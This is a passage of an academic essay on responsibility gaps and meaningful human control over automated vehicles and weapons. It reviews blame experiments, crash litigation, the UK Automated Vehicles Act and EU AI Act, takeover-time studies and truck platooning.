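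Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something a machine or organisation does, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to assign it to someone, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible. Fitting blame can therefore always be assigned, so the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

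This argument works only against their definition. Matthias described harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, which does not imply that blame is fitting. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe situations in which responsibility is "difficult or impossible" to attribute, and responsibility can be difficult to attribute without any contradiction. In a later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes revising the concept by splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

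Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's practical advice is more persuasive. They suggest two checks before anyone claims there is a responsibility gap. The first is whether blame is appropriate. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes has done nothing wrong, and neither has anyone else. The second is whether someone contributed to the harm earlier. In their example, safety officers at a factory fail to install crucial protections, and a machine later injures a worker. The people running the machine have an excuse, but the safety officers are to blame.

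Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to asking how much blame a human would deserve for doing what the machine did. Robert Sparrow observed that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did might immediately face war crimes charges. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and people accept that nobody may be to blame for what a young child does.

They say a machine or organisation has a control gap if its actual control over its behaviour falls short of the morally guided control it should have, or at least imitate. The test is whether the machine or organisation exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. In their view, the people who make, maintain and regulate it have a duty to prevent such gaps, and are to blame for a gap even if no accident follows, just as a drunk driver has already done wrong when she starts the car.

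This differs from the Delft definition, which asks whether a person satisfies the conditions for control. Two cases show how far the definitions can diverge:

- The commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon satisfies both tracking and tracing, so on the Delft definition there is no gap. On the risk-based definition there is a serious one.
- A slow shuttle runs safely on a fenced track, but its maker has gone bankrupt and nobody left understands it or answers for it. On the Delft definition there is a gap. On the risk-based definition there may be none.

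The risk-based definition is better at identifying systems that are dangerous now, and the Delft definition at identifying systems that nobody would be ready to fix if they became dangerous. Under either definition, engineers can remove a gap by restricting where a system operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The risk-based definition needs an account of how much risk is acceptable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke objected that the definition would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that machines may have to meet a higher standard, but they do not say how to set that standard. They also count a blameless accident as an acceptable risk. This is awkward for a theory meant to replace blame with risk, because one must first decide who is to blame to know which risks were acceptable.

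It also leaves little room for the case that troubled Matthias, in which careful makers could not have predicted how their learning machine would behave. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a control gap in a machine results from a failure by the people behind it. This is plausible when those people knew the machine was unpredictable, since they can answer for releasing it anyway, but much less plausible when nobody could have known how large the risk was.

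### Can society live with responsibility gaps?

Simpson and Müller's comparison with blameless bridge collapses implies that people can tolerate responsibility gaps if the risk is low enough. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome because they can spare people from making tragic choices.

The comparison assumes that standards of care already exist, but these can take a long time to develop. According to the NTSB, electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, began to appear in American cars in the 1990s, but a federal standard did not require it in all new light vehicles until September 2011. Until such a standard exists, each manufacturer decides what is safe enough. On Simpson and Müller's view, a responsibility gap is tolerable only if competent people have kept the risk low, so their argument gives no reason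 to tolerate control gaps and, if anything, requires people to close them first. A similar reply applies to tragic choices. Leaving such a choice to a machine may spare the driver, but an engineer still has to decide how the machine will behave.

Daniel Tigard denies that new technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that people hold one another responsible in many ways besides blame, such as by demanding an explanation, and that these practices are flexible enough to accommodate machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the name "deflationism" for views that dismiss the gap as a false problem. They agree that responsibility takes several forms, but conclude that gaps do exist because each form can be missing separately. For example, a company might pay compensation after a crash and still be unable to explain to the victim's family why the car did not brake.

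Tigard is right that people usually find someone to hold responsible after a crash. But if their practices are flexible, they can choose whoever was closest to the controls, and the Florida crash shows that this person may have been doing little to control the car.

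## Whether the person named responsible has control

A law or contract can name in advance the person who must answer for a crash, but this doesn't make that person any better able to prevent it. Someone can therefore be responsible for a system that nobody adequately controls, and the control gap may get little attention because there is a person to blame.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a collision and absorbing the force. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose.

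One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane. The flight computer, which normally blocks moves that could stall the plane, stopped doing so. One pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning went silent. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. This plane still had the old ones.

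Elish also explains how certification leads to pilots being blamed. Under American standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame right after a highly publicised accident.

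Calling someone a moral crumple zone implies that she got more blame than she deserved, so an analyst needs an independent view of how much control she had. Control is harder to judge for Flight 447 than the term suggests. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, but argues that their training and the cockpit design left them badly prepared. They made real errors, and blaming them was unfair because it left out everyone else's. Elish chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Others have since applied the idea to AI. In one example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, and the nurse assigned to check its advice is blamed for missing the mistake.

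### Whom people blame

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a driver less when she is less able to prevent a crash. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about one crash, in which a car had driven itself without trouble for a long time before encountering a situation it couldn't handle. The car signalled the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately, but she failed to do so and it crashed.

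In one version, Robyn had been watching the road. In the other four, Robyn had been distracted for a short or a long time, either deliberately (by looking for a podcast or reading the news) or by daydreaming. Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control from 0 to 100. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants rated Robyn by far the most responsible, about 56 points above the manufacturer and 65 points above the car. They rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware, and associated lower awareness with less ability to take control. But those who considered Robyn less able did not assign Robyn significantly less responsibility, or shift it to the manufacturer. They blamed a daydreaming Robyn about as much as one who was reading the news.

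The study's title describes these drivers as unable to reasonably avoid the crash, but the scenarios did not tell participants this. Participants read that Robyn failed to take over, without being told what research has found about how hard it is to supervise automation. Ability may also have a modest effect on blame. At the upper end of the 99 percent confidence interval, a driver rated 50 points less able would get about 11 points less blame, still small beside the 56-point gap between Robyn and the manufacturer. The comparison of short and long distractions is less reliable, because the paper's table describes even the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds". Finally, 201 of the 250 recruits rarely or never drove partly automated cars, so their views may change with experience.

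The simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* provides better evidence that some handovers are beyond a driver's ability. When the automated steering reached its limit in a bend, none of the 32 drivers managed to stay in their lane. The study suggests courts should reconsider what they expect of drivers in such cases.

People may blame drivers for breaking a rule they accepted, even if it is hard to follow. Many of Beckers and colleagues' participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use the automation and should have known it could fail. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) also found that blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether the offender was a human or a machine. An earlier survey of almost 5,000 people, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, seems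 to conflict with this finding, because human drivers got more blame than the car when both made mistakes.

People assign responsibility partly by what they expect someone to foresee, even when that person has no controls to use. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, comparing the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three was driving, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants assigned more responsibility to the people in the driverless vehicles. They expected these people to foresee what might happen, though they did not think these people had more control.

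The amount of blame in such cases may still be small. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (Pöllänen, Read and colleagues, 2020) found that users of fully autonomous cars received little blame, while manufacturers and the government received a lot. *Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023) also found that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. People seem to make far more allowances for someone who has no steering wheel than for someone who has one but can't use it in time.

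### Two crashes in court

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver faced criminal charges. Elish recounts that within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

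Vasquez was better equipped to supervise the car than the buyer of a Level 2 car is. Watching the road was her paid job, and she had the authority to brake at any time. Federal investigators concluded that she was looking at her phone, so some of the blame was fair. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its managers had the knowledge, the authority and months in which to change that arrangement, and none of them faced charges.

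A civil court can divide fault among several parties. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent and Tesla 33 percent at fault. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but Tesla could still appeal.

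The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Investigators had found the same weakness after the fatal Florida crash of 2016. A jury assigns percentages of fault without giving reasons, so the verdict doesn't show whether this argument persuaded the jurors. The percentages also don't measure control. The driver was the only person who could have braked at that junction, but only Tesla could have kept Autopilot from operating there.

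Juries also have to put all the fault on people and companies, because a machine can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two scenarios each about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first the participants could assign fault to the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it or the AI itself, and 36 percent of them put some on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Where participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and car crashes may work differently, but blame taken off a machine may not go to the company behind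 it.

### The British law

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 names responsible parties in advance, and in doing so it moves much of the responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. The government planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act distinguishes three roles:

- The *user-in-charge* sits where she could take the controls while an authorised feature is driving. She can't be prosecuted for how the car drives during that time. The car may ask her to take over, and once the period for doing so runs out, she is responsible as a driver again. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
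- The *authorised self-driving entity*, typically a manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime.
- A *licensed operator* oversees journeys that need no user-in-charge, such as those of a driverless taxi. It must detect problems during the journey and respond to them.

These duties fit the parties' abilities fairly well. The user-in-charge has to respond to a request, which is much easier than watching for a failure that may never come. The Act also makes adequate warning a condition of authorisation, and the car must cope safely if she doesn't respond. Her position therefore depends on how well the regulator estimates the time people need. The self-driving entity knows the software but can change it only before or between journeys, and its duty is to act at those times.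 The operator is in a weaker position, because it can respond only to problems that the car reports or its remote staff notice.

The Act's main limitation is its definition of self-driving, which covers a car only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. Level 2 cars don't meet this definition, so their drivers get no immunity and remain responsible in the ordinary way, even though they are the drivers whose ability to supervise is most in doubt.

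### The European law

The European Union's AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate EU legislation on vehicle approval, and a private car owner would not be a deployer. Its oversight rules matter more for other systems, such as those that rank job applicants.

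Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

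Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

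The table compares what each party's duty presupposes with what the party is likely to have.

| Party | Knowledge | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge (UK) | Needs to notice a request and know how to drive | Full, once she takes over | Enough, if the regulator approved a realistic warning period |
| Self-driving entity (UK) | Best informed about the software | Can change or withdraw the feature | Before and between journeys |
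| Licensed operator (UK) | Depends on what cars report | Can intervene or suspend the service | Depends on staffing and the type of problem |
| Provider (EU) | Knows the design, but not every use | Can redesign the system | Mostly before use |
| Deployer (EU) | Depends on the provider's instructions | Decides how to use it and who oversees it | Before and during use |
| Person assigned to oversight (EU) | Must have training | Must have it | Not mentioned in Article 26(2) |

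The last row shows the clearest weakness. A recruiter could be well trained and free to overrule a ranking of applicants, but have only thirty seconds to assess each applicant. "Support" arguably includes enough time, but an employer under pressure to cut costs may read it differently. Some supervisors will also have another job. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) points out that the crew of an automated ambulance might have to treat a patient and supervise the driving.

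Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, but awareness alone may not correct it. The deployer has the legal duty to arrange proper oversight, which is sensible because the deployer decides how many people to employ. But the overseer is closest to the decision, and if something goes wrong, her employer can point to her training and authority as proof that she should have stopped it.

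### What regulators are being asked to do

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report what 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government demanded at a workshop. The participants thought that drivers of Level 2 and 3 cars often lack meaningful control because the task, their abilities and their understanding of the car don't match. They also distinguished "nominal liability" from real responsibility. A rule that assigns accountability may not solve the underlying problem.

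They proposed three main changes:

- Authorities should assess drivers repeatedly, instead of relying on one test taken years earlier, and could adjust the assessment when a car's software changes.
- Safety certification should also be continuous, and should cover software updates that alter how a car behaves.
- Governments, manufacturers and researchers should form "learning communities" around specific uses, such as lorries or public transport.

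Calvert and Zgonnikov add that regulators can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately. This is the strongest of the demands, and it addresses Elish's complaint that regulators certify autopilots as software, although an autopilot works only with a pilot. A joint test could fail a car because ordinary people can't take over in time, even if the software meets its specification.

Continuous driver assessment is less convincing on its own. It might correct misunderstandings, but it would not stop a driver's attention from drifting, and even the Air France pilots were professionals with regular training. It could also strengthen the case for blaming the driver, since the authorities would have certified her as competent. The workshop was small, and Calvert and Zgonnikov note that its conclusions are not necessarily their own. They also say Level 3 drivers must supervise the car, which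 SAE International's standard does not require.

### Who must control a weapon

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have been less specific about who must have control. In 2019 the treaty's member states endorsed principles under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and armed forces operate autonomous systems within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

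In 2023 the states asked a group of government experts to work out elements of a possible agreement by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be legally binding. The group's 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the word American officials prefer, with "control", the word campaigners wanted. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block stricter wording.

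Many people contribute to a planned strike, so it is reasonable to say that the chain of command must exercise control. But that does not identify a particular person, and the people in the chain differ in what they can do. The commander who approved a target can call off the attack but may not know that the scene has since changed, while the operator may see the change but have only seconds to act. If the weapon selects its own target after launch, both may learn of its choice too late to stop the attack.

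## What studies of drivers show

Designers and lawmakers often rely on the person closest to a system to step in when it fails. Researchers have tested whether drivers can do this by timing how quickly they take over, asking them how they supervise the automation, and comparing how much control they feel they have with what they do.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to respond when a Level 3 car asks her to resume driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured it for routine handovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit, because most earlier research had concentrated on emergencies. They tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes with another task to do. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless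 cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

The spread matters because carmakers have to decide how much warning to give. If they choose the median time, half of all responses will come too late. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton said that designers should accommodate the full range.

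The longest time may overstate how long that driver needed, because nothing was urgent and she may have finished what she was doing first. But the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, which gave drivers little chance to stop thinking about the road. Someone who has been reading for an hour might respond more slowly.

In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise newer research. A meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the alert combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. A review of 36 simulator experiments found that urgency, other activities and the complexity of the scene affected both how quickly people took over and how well they drove afterwards. Drivers also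 responded faster on real roads than in simulators, and improved over repeated rides.

One road study in the summary found that a driver's visual attention to the road ahead can take at least 15 seconds to return to normal. A driver may therefore be steering well before she fully understands the traffic around her, so a short takeover time can make her seem to have regained more control than she has.

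Bazilinskyy and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight Dutch driving assessors, who train future examiners. Each sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live video of the road, while a hidden professional driver drove. In real traffic jams, the assessors could let the "automation" drive and knew they did not have to watch the road, but most kept watching. This is weak evidence about ordinary owners, because the rides were short and assessors supervise drivers for a living. They also had to think aloud throughout, which makes it hard to stop paying attention.

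Takeover times describe a favourable case, because the car alerts the driver to take over. A Level 2 car may fail without warning, so its driver has to notice the failure before she can respond.

### Who teaches drivers what the car can do

A driver who does not know what her car can do is less likely to notice when it goes wrong. *A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-hour focus group with 11 Dutch examiners in September 2018. The examiners agreed that many people do not understand the assistance systems in their cars, and that nobody makes sure they do. Buyers often receive no instruction. The examiners did not blame drivers or anyone else for this, because they saw nobody in the chain from development to sale whose job was to explain the systems. They said that training new drivers was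 not their job either.

They gave the example of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind other traffic. A driver who leaves a busy motorway may forget that it is on. Once the road ahead is clear, the car accelerates up the exit ramp.

Tracing can therefore fail even when everyone is conscientious, simply because nobody has the task of passing the engineers' knowledge on to the driver.

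The examiners, who supervise learner drivers themselves, also doubted that most people could learn to supervise a car. They described supervising as very demanding work that takes extensive training, and for this reason they recommended abolishing SAE Levels 3 and 4. Their argument applies better to Level 2, since a Level 3 driver does not have to supervise. The examiners disagreed about how to remedy poor understanding. Some thought drivers would learn from experience, while others wanted training before anything went wrong.

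These are the opinions of 11 people, reconstructed from minutes and the lead author's memory, so they cannot show how many drivers misunderstand their cars. The examiners were better placed to say whether anyone tests that understanding, and Heikoop and colleagues confirm that drivers did not need to know anything about automation. A later Delft thesis, *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, developed a matrix for examiners to assess how safely a candidate uses assistance systems. Changing the exam would still not test people who already have a licence.

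### What Tesla drivers reported

Researchers at Delft interviewed 103 users of two Level 2 systems, Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an early-access version of a feature that also drove on city streets. Two published analyses use 99 of these interviews and appear as chapters 5 and 6 of Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. Because both chapters use the same interviews, they cannot confirm each other as separate samples would.

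The researchers found participants through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals. Tesla had chosen which drivers could use FSD Beta, partly by their safety scores, and had warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The participants were therefore largely enthusiasts whom Tesla considered careful. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Participants described when they felt safe or unsafe and how their trust had changed. They also said whether they usually kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert and were ready to intervene. The interviewers did not introduce the idea of meaningful human control.

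In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched the transcripts for driving words, such as "brake", near words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and, if it had, counted it as tracking her reasons. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

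| What the driver felt | The car did what she wanted | The car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

These are counts of passages, so a driver who spoke at length can be counted several times. The method also partly creates the link between feeling unsafe and unwanted behaviour, because drivers who explain why they felt unsafe will usually describe something the car did wrong.

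The 13 passages in which drivers felt safe despite unwanted behaviour are more informative. One driver felt safe even though the car might brake suddenly, because they could quickly override it with the accelerator. Another felt safe when the car made puzzling lane changes, because the lane it chose repeatedly turned out to be faster. Only the first driver's reason concerned control, since the second relied on the car being right rather than on being able to intervene.

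*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined whether four safety features behaved as Tesla said they should, and whether drivers felt safe with them or trusted them. Lane-keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both tests in more than 80 percent of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings prevented crashes that drivers did not see coming, but they also reacted to obstacles that were not there and missed debris on the road. Chapter 6 of the dissertation gives these results in detail.

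Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla described but did not meet the driver's expectations. For example, one car braked for a vehicle 200 metres ahead that would easily have turned off the road in time. Another stayed in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked cars.

The second test uses a driver's feeling of safety as a sign that the car met her expectations. But the 2024 analysis had already shown that drivers can feel safe when the car does something they did not want, so the test can miss failures of tracking.

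To assess tracing, the researchers compared drivers' answers with Tesla's instructions. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, 13 mentioned keeping one hand on it, and 16 said it depended on which system they were using. One driver rested both hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever an attention prompt appeared. Drivers tended to be more relaxed with Autopilot on motorways and more alert with FSD Beta, which they trusted less. One no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Others said automation made them more attentive because they could check their mirrors and look further ahead.

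Nineteen drivers said that they remained in control and responsible, and the analysis lists no group who denied it. But the researchers kept only themes that at least five drivers had mentioned, so the results would not show disagreement from four or fewer. The researchers also did not have a second person check their classification of the answers, and they did not compare the answers with data from the cars.

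Even with these limits, the interviews give good reason to doubt that accepting responsibility is enough to make people supervise properly. A proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation claims that an operator will keep feeling responsible only if she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews support a weaker claim, that perceiving hazard keeps drivers alert, since relaxed drivers still said they were responsible. Even this is worrying, because it suggests that people will supervise a car less carefully as it improves.

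### Comparing what drivers feel with what they do

Interviews can't show whether drivers do what they say, so George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recorded both behaviour and ratings in a simulator for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*. The experiment, which is also chapter 7 of the dissertation, involved 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the university's student and research community. They wore virtual reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. They could steer, but the car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated runs, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

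The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering:

- In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at the same time. She can feel where the automation wants to go and correct it continuously.
- In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation lets go when the driver pushes hard enough, and gradually returns once she has stopped pushing for more than a second.

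After each run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The simulator recorded how quickly they reacted, how hard they steered, how much they and the automation pushed against each other, and how close they came to a collision.

Drivers' behaviour and ratings broadly agreed across the two designs. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less force and had more time to spare before a collision. They also gave higher ratings for control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust, although George and colleagues treat these rating differences as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high for both designs and did not differ significantly.

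The difference in reaction times is less certain than it looks, because the researchers timed a different event in each design. In shared control, they timed when the driver's force on the wheel began to oppose the automation's, and in traded control, when the driver took over the steering. A driver in shared control might therefore have counted as reacting quickly merely by holding the wheel still.

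George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between specific measurements and ratings, after accounting for which design the driver used. The agreement mostly disappeared in these comparisons.

| What drivers rated | What the researchers expected to go with a higher rating | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions, less force, fewer steering reversals, smoother driving, more time before a collision | *Slower* reactions went with higher ratings; no clear link for the other four |
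| The car understood me | Less conflict over the wheel, fewer takeovers | Less conflict went with higher ratings; no clear link for takeovers |
| I understood the car | Less conflict, fewer reversals | No clear link |
| We worked together | Less conflict, less force, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | No clear link |
| I felt responsible | More takeovers, larger departures from the automation's path | No clear link |

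Only one of the 15 predictions held, and one result was the opposite of what was predicted. With so many tests, a few links can look significant by chance. The link between conflict and feeling understood (p = 0.001) remains significant after a strict correction for this, but the unexpected result for reaction times (p = 0.014) does not. The other 13 tests found no significant link, but a sample of 24 people can easily miss a modest effect.

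### Why feeling in control is not enough

George and colleagues consider two explanations for the link between slow reactions and a stronger feeling of control. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent. But complacency should slow reactions, and shared control produced both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. Alternatively, a late reaction requires a larger correction, and turning the wheel further may make drivers feel more in control. If so, a driver can feel more in control because she reacted late. The experiment did not test either explanation.

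Drivers could also feel understood by automation that followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to individual drivers. Ratings were higher when the driver's steering conflicted less with the automation's. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning could therefore create a feeling of mutual understanding without any real responsiveness. A manufacturer could improve its ratings by making the steering gentler, without making the car any better at tracking what the driver wants.

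Ratings of responsibility have a similar problem. The drivers knew beforehand that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene. George and colleagues think this was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system limited their ability to act on it. The Tesla drivers also accepted responsibility, much as participants in the blame experiments held a driver responsible regardless of her ability.

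What drivers feel is still relevant to tracing, because part of the tracing condition is that somebody accepts responsibility, and asking people is a reasonable way to find out whether they do. Earlier research also suggests that people are less willing to accept moral responsibility for an action if they don't feel that they caused it. A design that makes a driver feel like a passenger may therefore weaken her supervision. But her understanding and ability need separate tests. The simulator study of automated steering in a bend showed that drivers would leave their lane, which a questionnaire about how much control they felt could not have shown.

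The Delft experiment tested drivers' ability only under favourable conditions. Drivers expected the automation to fail, it failed in every automated run, and each run lasted less than two minutes. The owner of a Level 2 car, however, may have to notice its first serious error after months of good performance.

### Designers, managers and regulators

George and colleagues studied only drivers, and they recommend that future experiments include people at other levels of design and operation. Those people will be difficult to study. A researcher can put a driver in a simulator and see within seconds whether she acts in time, but a manager's decision to release software may take months and involve many colleagues, and most of the evidence is in the company's files.

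Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. Their evidence on tracing is limited to drivers, many of whom supervise unevenly. But the tracing condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, and an engineer at Tesla might qualify. The researchers assessed the driver because Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible, so they adopted the company's view of who should answer for the car. They also took Tesla's expectations from its website and did not interview anyone who designed the features.

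Driver studies can still provide evidence about what designers ought to know. After Eriksson and Stanton's results, for example, a carmaker has little excuse to assume that every driver will respond to a routine request within a few seconds. To find out whether anyone at the company meets the tracing condition, a researcher would have to ask who chose the warning time, what data they had seen, and whether they saw it as their job to protect the slowest drivers.

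## Finding gaps before a system is used

Studies of drivers show what people can do when a car needs them. Designers can compare this with what a new system will demand, and so find some control gaps before anyone gets hurt. The methods developed at Delft can be combined into a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose one situation the system could meet, such as a closed lane at night.
2. List the people who can affect what the system does there, including those who made their decisions long before.
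3. Write down what each of them must know and do for the situation to end well.
4. Compare this with what each of them can know and do, using evidence about real people where it exists.
5. Examine every handover. Who gives up the task, how does the next person learn of it, and how long does that person need?
6. Mark the situation as a gap if nobody on the list has the understanding, the ability and the sense of responsibility it calls for.

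The Integrated System Proximity framework can help with the second step, and the evaluation cascade can score the fourth. The first step is the hardest to do well, because the analysis can't find a gap in a situation nobody thought of.

### Trucks in a platoon

In a truck platoon, two or more trucks drive very close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel. The following trucks can stay less than a second behind because a wireless link signals almost instantly when the lead truck brakes or accelerates. Before full-scale platooning was in operation, *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) examined who controls such a platoon.

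The lead driver drives more or less normally, perhaps with adaptive cruise control. A following driver's role depends on the design. In "supported" platooning, the system controls her speed while she steers and watches the road. In "autonomous" platooning, she is only a back-up. Some designs put her 0.6 seconds behind the truck ahead, which is about 13 metres at 80 km/h, so she mostly sees the back of a trailer.

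The table rearranges the problems that Calvert and colleagues found for each role.

| Who | What they must do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Lead driver | Drive or supervise the lead truck, knowing that others will follow | Fatigue, distracting displays, fading attention, poor knowledge of the system |
| Following drivers | Supervise their own trucks and take over if necessary | All of the above, plus a blocked view, little to do, little influence over the platoon and unclear responsibility |
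| Designers | Define the conditions a platoon can handle, and what happens outside them | No definition covers everything, and the software may not recognise that it has left its domain |
| Road authorities and other outsiders | Keep roads, rules and traffic suitable for platoons | Inadequate rules; poor coordination between platoons and other road users |

A platoon can also "flicker" in and out of its operational design domain, for example when lane markings are missing for a short stretch after roadworks. An emergency stop would be excessive, but a driver may not have time to take over.

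### The closed lane

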